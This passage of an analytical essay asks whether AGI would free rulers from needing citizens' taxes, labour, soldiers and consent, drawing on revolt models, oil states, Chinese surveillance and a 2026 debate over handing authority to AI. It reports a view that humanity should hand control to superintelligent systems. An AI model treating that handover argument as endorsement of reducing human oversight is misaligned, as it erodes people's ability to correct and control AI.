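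Entertainment might also pacify followers, even if it fails to pacify leaders. Turchin told a reader that change takes both a mass movement and dissident elites, so elites such as unemployed lawyers would achieve little if everyone else stayed at home to play. This is probably the best defence of the proposal against his argument, but there is little evidence for it, and Russians used VKontakte, which they had joined mainly for fun, to organise protests.

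When a reader asked what could be done with surplus elites, Turchin suggested creating state jobs, opting out of the competition, ending the flow of wealth from workers to the rich and, less seriously, colonising the solar system. All of these except opting out would give ambitious people a real position or reduce the inequality that angers others. A government that had automated most work could still create real positions in courts, councils and public inquiries, but only if it let the people in them make decisions.

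## Would elites still need the consent of citizens?

A government has a practical reason to give people cash and games only if it needs something from them. Governments now need a good deal from their citizens, but AGI could replace much of what citizens provide.

| What rulers need | How citizens can withhold it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Earning less, hiding income, moving abroad | Taxes on AI companies |
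| Labour | Striking | AI and robots |
| Soldiers and police | Refusing to enlist or to obey orders | Autonomous weapons and surveillance |
| Votes | Voting for someone else | Nothing, as long as elections decide who governs |
| The absence of revolt | Revolting | Nothing, but automated forces could make revolt hopeless |

A dictator can do without honest votes but still needs the rest, at least from part of the population.

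### When a revolt pays

Britain's ruling class extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 to people who had good reason to tax it. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote mainly to avoid a revolution.

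In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can overthrow the elite and share out its property, but a revolt permanently destroys part of the economy. They revolt when:

μ × Y ÷ N > y

Here Y is the country's total income, μ is the share that survives a revolt, N is the number of poor people and y is what each of them gets under the present order.

Suppose a country has 80 workers who earn $5,000 a year each and 20 owners who earn $30,000 each, so its total income is $1 million. If a revolt would destroy 40 percent of the economy, each worker would end up with:

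0.6 × $1,000,000 ÷ 80 = $7,500

This is more than $5,000, so the workers will revolt unless the owners give each of them another $2,500 a year. The owners pay because they would lose everything in a revolt. The table shows what happens as revolts become more destructive.

| Share of the economy destroyed | Worker's income after a revolt | Concession per worker | Total cost to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
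| 40% | $7,500 | $2,500 | $200,000 |
| 50% | $6,250 | $1,250 | $100,000 |
| 60% | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | $1,250 | $0 | $0 |

The workers are as poor in the last row as in the first, and may be as angry, but the owners no longer have a selfish reason to give them anything.

The model also explains why elites sometimes have to concede the vote instead of money. Suppose the workers are organised enough to revolt in only one year out of ten. The owners will pay in that year and stop once the danger has passed. If the workers care as much about future income as present income, a payment that comes one year in ten must be ten times as large to match $2,500 every year:

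10 × $2,500 × 80 workers = $2 million

The owners can't pay this amount, because it is twice the country's income. They can instead offer the vote, which lets the majority set taxes every year. If the threat were present in nine years out of ten, the owners could keep power by paying about $2,800 in those years. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

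Entertainment can reduce the concession the owners need to make. West German television, for example, seems to have made life in East Germany easier to bear. Suppose games similarly make life under the owners as attractive to each worker as another $1,000 a year would. The owners could then cut the concession from $2,500 to $1,500, saving $80,000 a year, which is the most they would pay for the games. If a revolt would destroy at least 60 percent of the economy, the owners concede nothing even without games, so the games would save them nothing.

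Pacification is therefore worth paying for only while revolt remains possible. In the model, all the poor act together and every revolt succeeds. Real rulers are less certain of the danger than the model's owners are, but they may still pay for some pacification as a precaution, even if they think a revolt is unlikely.

### How AGI could remove the need

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people make them money or could remove them from power. AGI would provide money without people, as oil does for some governments. For example, parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to fund schools because it would gain nothing financially from training future workers.

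Drago and Laine suggest that tax revenue could serve as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country (mostly rich democracies) in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a share close to Saudi Arabia's, a government could neglect most of its population without losing much money. AI could also reduce a government's dependence on its citizens more than oil does, because oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices. Rulers of oil states also have a reason to develop other industries, because oil may run out or lose its value.

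Elites could stop needing citizens' consent without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of choices that each look sensible. A tax office replaces its clerks because software is cheaper, and an army buys autonomous drones because a rival has them. Together, such choices remove the people who could have objected to an order or slowed it down.

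Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in basic income. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to prosper, but citizens who live on government payments depend on the government instead. They add that an AI economy might make virtual worlds and pleasurable drugs cheap but food more expensive, because it would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or a political backlash could interrupt it and give people time to respond. But an interruption could also help a ruler who had already automated the police.

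In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti argues that people could lose their power even if everyone still had a job. New jobs might be in fields where customers want a human, such as therapy, teaching and live performance. These jobs may be pleasant, but a strike by podcasters or personal chefs would not bring a government down. In France, by contrast, services make up about 80 percent of the economy, yet strikes in the other 20 percent can still paralyse it.

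Borretti argues that a group has power when it can coordinate and can threaten to use violence or withhold essential work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered to act together. After AGI, people might be able to communicate easily but have no such threat to make. Surveillance could then prevent them from coordinating as well. Borretti admits that the argument is hard to disprove because, if it is right, democracies may look healthy until the last essential jobs disappear.

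The same changes would also make a successful revolt far more rewarding. Suppose automation raises total income in the example from $1 million to $100 million, all of it goes to the owners, and the workers' wages fall to zero. Even if a revolt destroyed 99 percent of the economy, each worker would get:

0.01 × $100,000,000 ÷ 80 = $12,500

This is two and a half times the old wage. The owners could safely share nothing only if a revolt were almost certain to fail, or if they could disable the machines before anyone seized them. AGI would make people's consent irrelevant only if it came close to creating one of these conditions. Otherwise the owners would still have a strong reason to pay to keep people calm.

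### Oil wealth

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that can do without their citizens' taxes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Drago and Laine quote figures from Eibl and Hertog that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

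Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, the country was fighting a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and he spent heavily on public services. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well. The comparison also shows that oil money alone doesn't determine how rulers treat people, although a comparison of only two countries can't rule out other explanations, such as the two rulers' characters.

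Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Comparisons between countries tend to find that those with more oil are more often dictatorships. But Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Weak states may have governed badly and also failed to develop other industries, which would leave them dependent on oil. Andersen and Ross replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and began to keep more of the profits.

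Existing institutions also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, a stable democracy when it found oil, now has a public investment fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. This is encouraging for countries that are democratic when AGI arrives, but Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to run the country, so its experience can't show whether democracy would survive if the state needed neither their taxes nor their labor.

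### Mass armies and refused orders

States that needed mass armies had another reason to treat people well. Drago and Laine describe research on the ancient world, where scarce bronze weapons favoured a small class of chariot-riding warriors. Cheaper iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and inequality fell. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in 1918.

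Armies and votes are only loosely linked, however. Britain's three nineteenth-century voting reforms came when it had a volunteer army, while the Soviet Union conscripted millions of people who had no real say in government. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away. People can evidently keep rights after one of the original reasons for granting them has gone, at least while rulers still need the public in other ways.

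Soldiers and police also limit a government's power because they can refuse to attack a crowd. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had been ordered to fire on protesters mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. But one officer's refusal does not always prevent an attack. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him and used other commanders, whose troops carried out the massacre.

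Automation would reduce the number of people in a position to refuse. Suppose an order to fire has to pass through 100 officers, each with a 2 percent chance of refusing it. The chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

If the order needs only five people, the chance is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 percent

The real difference could be larger, because one officer's refusal may encourage others. A ruler could also choose five loyal people much more easily than a hundred.

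### Facial recognition in China

Surveillance can weaken protest well before any state has a robot army. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese authorities' purchases of facial-recognition systems. They used records of 9,267 incidents of political unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

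Beraja and colleagues found that local unrest led authorities to buy more facial recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The buyers included city police departments, according to MIT Economics' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*. The contracts also helped AI companies develop better products, so protests indirectly improved the technology that made later protests harder.

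This is good evidence that AI can make protest harder, but not that it can make unrest impossible. The incidents come from a database of news reports, so if the authorities also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the study would overstate the fall. The police also still need officers to act on what the cameras find. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite the cameras. The government abandoned most of those restrictions within weeks, though it had other reasons to do so, including the economic cost.

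### Why elites might share power anyway

Elites are rarely united. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss one explanation of the spread of the vote, which is that factions within the elite brought in new voters to strengthen themselves against rivals. AI companies, generals and politicians might compete for public support in the same way, and Turchin's counter-elites would have strong reasons to do so too. But a faction gains from public support only if the public can still do something for it, such as vote in elections that decide who governs. If power goes to the side with more drones instead, having a million supporters may not be valuable.

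It isn't clear whether automated armies would make coups more common. Drago and Laine note that a coup would need fewer people, but that whoever controls the software could restrict the army more tightly. If elites feared one another's automated armies, they might prefer to settle disputes in court. The owner of a data centre, for example, needs someone to enforce his property rights against a president who wants to seize it. Courts that protected elites in this way could protect other people too.

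Elections might also survive because nobody powerful wants to risk abolishing them. Borretti considers this the most likely way his prediction could fail. He gives the example of pensioners, who don't work or fight but, he argues, are the most powerful group in Western countries because the people with the jobs and guns don't want chaos. Pensioners have working children, though, and most workers expect to retire one day. A population in which hardly anyone works would have fewer such allies.

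Abundance would make generosity cheap. In the example, guaranteeing each worker $7,500 originally cost the owners $200,000, a third of their income. Once they earn $100 million and the workers earn nothing, it costs:

80 × $7,500 = $600,000, or 0.6 percent of their income

Some owners would surely pay this because they care about other people. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably contributed to the spread of the vote, especially to women. Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how generous rich countries are to people who can't vote them out or overthrow them. In recent years it has been around 0.3 percent of their national income. The same share of $100 million would give each worker:

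0.003 × $100,000,000 ÷ 80 = $3,750

That is three quarters of the old wage, so in a very rich economy even weak goodwill could prevent destitution if prices stayed the same. But the workers would have no way to object if the owners later lost interest. Governments can cut aid budgets in a single year, and the recipients have little say. Drago and Laine also doubt that wealth would end competition between states, and this competition could push even a well-meaning government to spend on weapons or data centres instead.

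### The argument of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over how much authority people should give AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.

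Rival executives objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

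Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei opposed AI governing society but distinguished this from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report. In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei also accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

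Amodei's distinction is useful, but it is less clear when applied to force. Guarding a parliament or breaking up a demonstration is a task, and a government that automates enough of these tasks no longer needs its police to agree with it. The executives were also mainly discussing whether humans or machines should be in charge, but a small group of humans could keep perfect control of its AI and use it to ignore everyone else.

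The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to the question of consent on 30 November. He said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and that elected governments serving the public should shape the technology's future (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: that AI does what people want and people can step in when it goes wrong, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good.

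These aims would make it harder for companies to hide dangerous systems, but they wouldn't stop an elected government from automating its police and then ignoring its voters. Agreement also looks difficult. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Donald Trump told the United Nations he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence".

### Ways to keep some leverage

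Most proposals try to preserve one of the things that rulers now need from citizens, or to give citizens a new source of power.

Broad ownership of capital would replace wages with a share of what the machines earn. Drago and Laine suggest a national fund that holds stakes in highly automated companies and must pay a fixed percentage to citizens. Such a fund is more secure than a benefit that ministers set each year, but the government still controls it, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues see in basic income. Shares that people own individually would be harder to take away, especially if they carried votes in the companies. But people who needed money might sell them, and the shares would have value only while courts enforced property rights.

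Drago and Laine would also favour AI that helps people work over AI that replaces them, and would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They accept that this can't keep human labour valuable forever, but hope it would give people several years to build up wealth and reform their governments. People may have less time than Drago and Laine thought. When they wrote in April 2025, the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, the research group METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

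Legal limits on automated force would directly address the most dangerous change. A law could require a human officer to approve every use of force against people inside the country, divide control of automated weapons between several institutions, and make it a crime to build systems that carry out unlawful orders. The number of people whose approval is needed would matter as much as the requirement for human approval, as the example of the 100 officers suggests. If one official could approve a thousand drone strikes with a single click, a human would still be in control, but there would be very little chance of anyone refusing.

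A country that feared invasion might reject limits on its army, for the reason Amodei gave about autonomous weapons. It could still keep human police while automating its defences against other states. But a ruler could use those defences against the capital, so the law would need physical and technical safeguards that did not depend on his goodwill.

| Proposal | What it preserves | Main weakness |
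|---|---|---|
| National investment fund | Income without wages | The government can change the rules |
| Individually owned shares | Income and some control of companies | People may sell, and courts must protect owners |
| AI that assists workers | The value of labour | Probably temporary |
| Limits on automated force | The chance that someone refuses an order | Military rivalry, and rulers who break the law |
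| Stronger courts and elections | The power to remove rulers | Needs someone to enforce the result |

The proposals depend on one another. Shares are of little use without courts, whose rulings matter little if the president's drones obey only the president. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop people from gradually losing influence.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens win lasting rights when they are strong enough to threaten the elite but expect to be weaker later. The model assumes that elites can't take back the vote once granted, but their paper *A Theory of Political Transitions* argues that the rich may stage a coup to escape redistribution. Automated forces could allow such a coup with few soldiers. Citizens would therefore have the best chance of winning limits on those forces while governments still need people to work, pay taxes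 and serve in the police.
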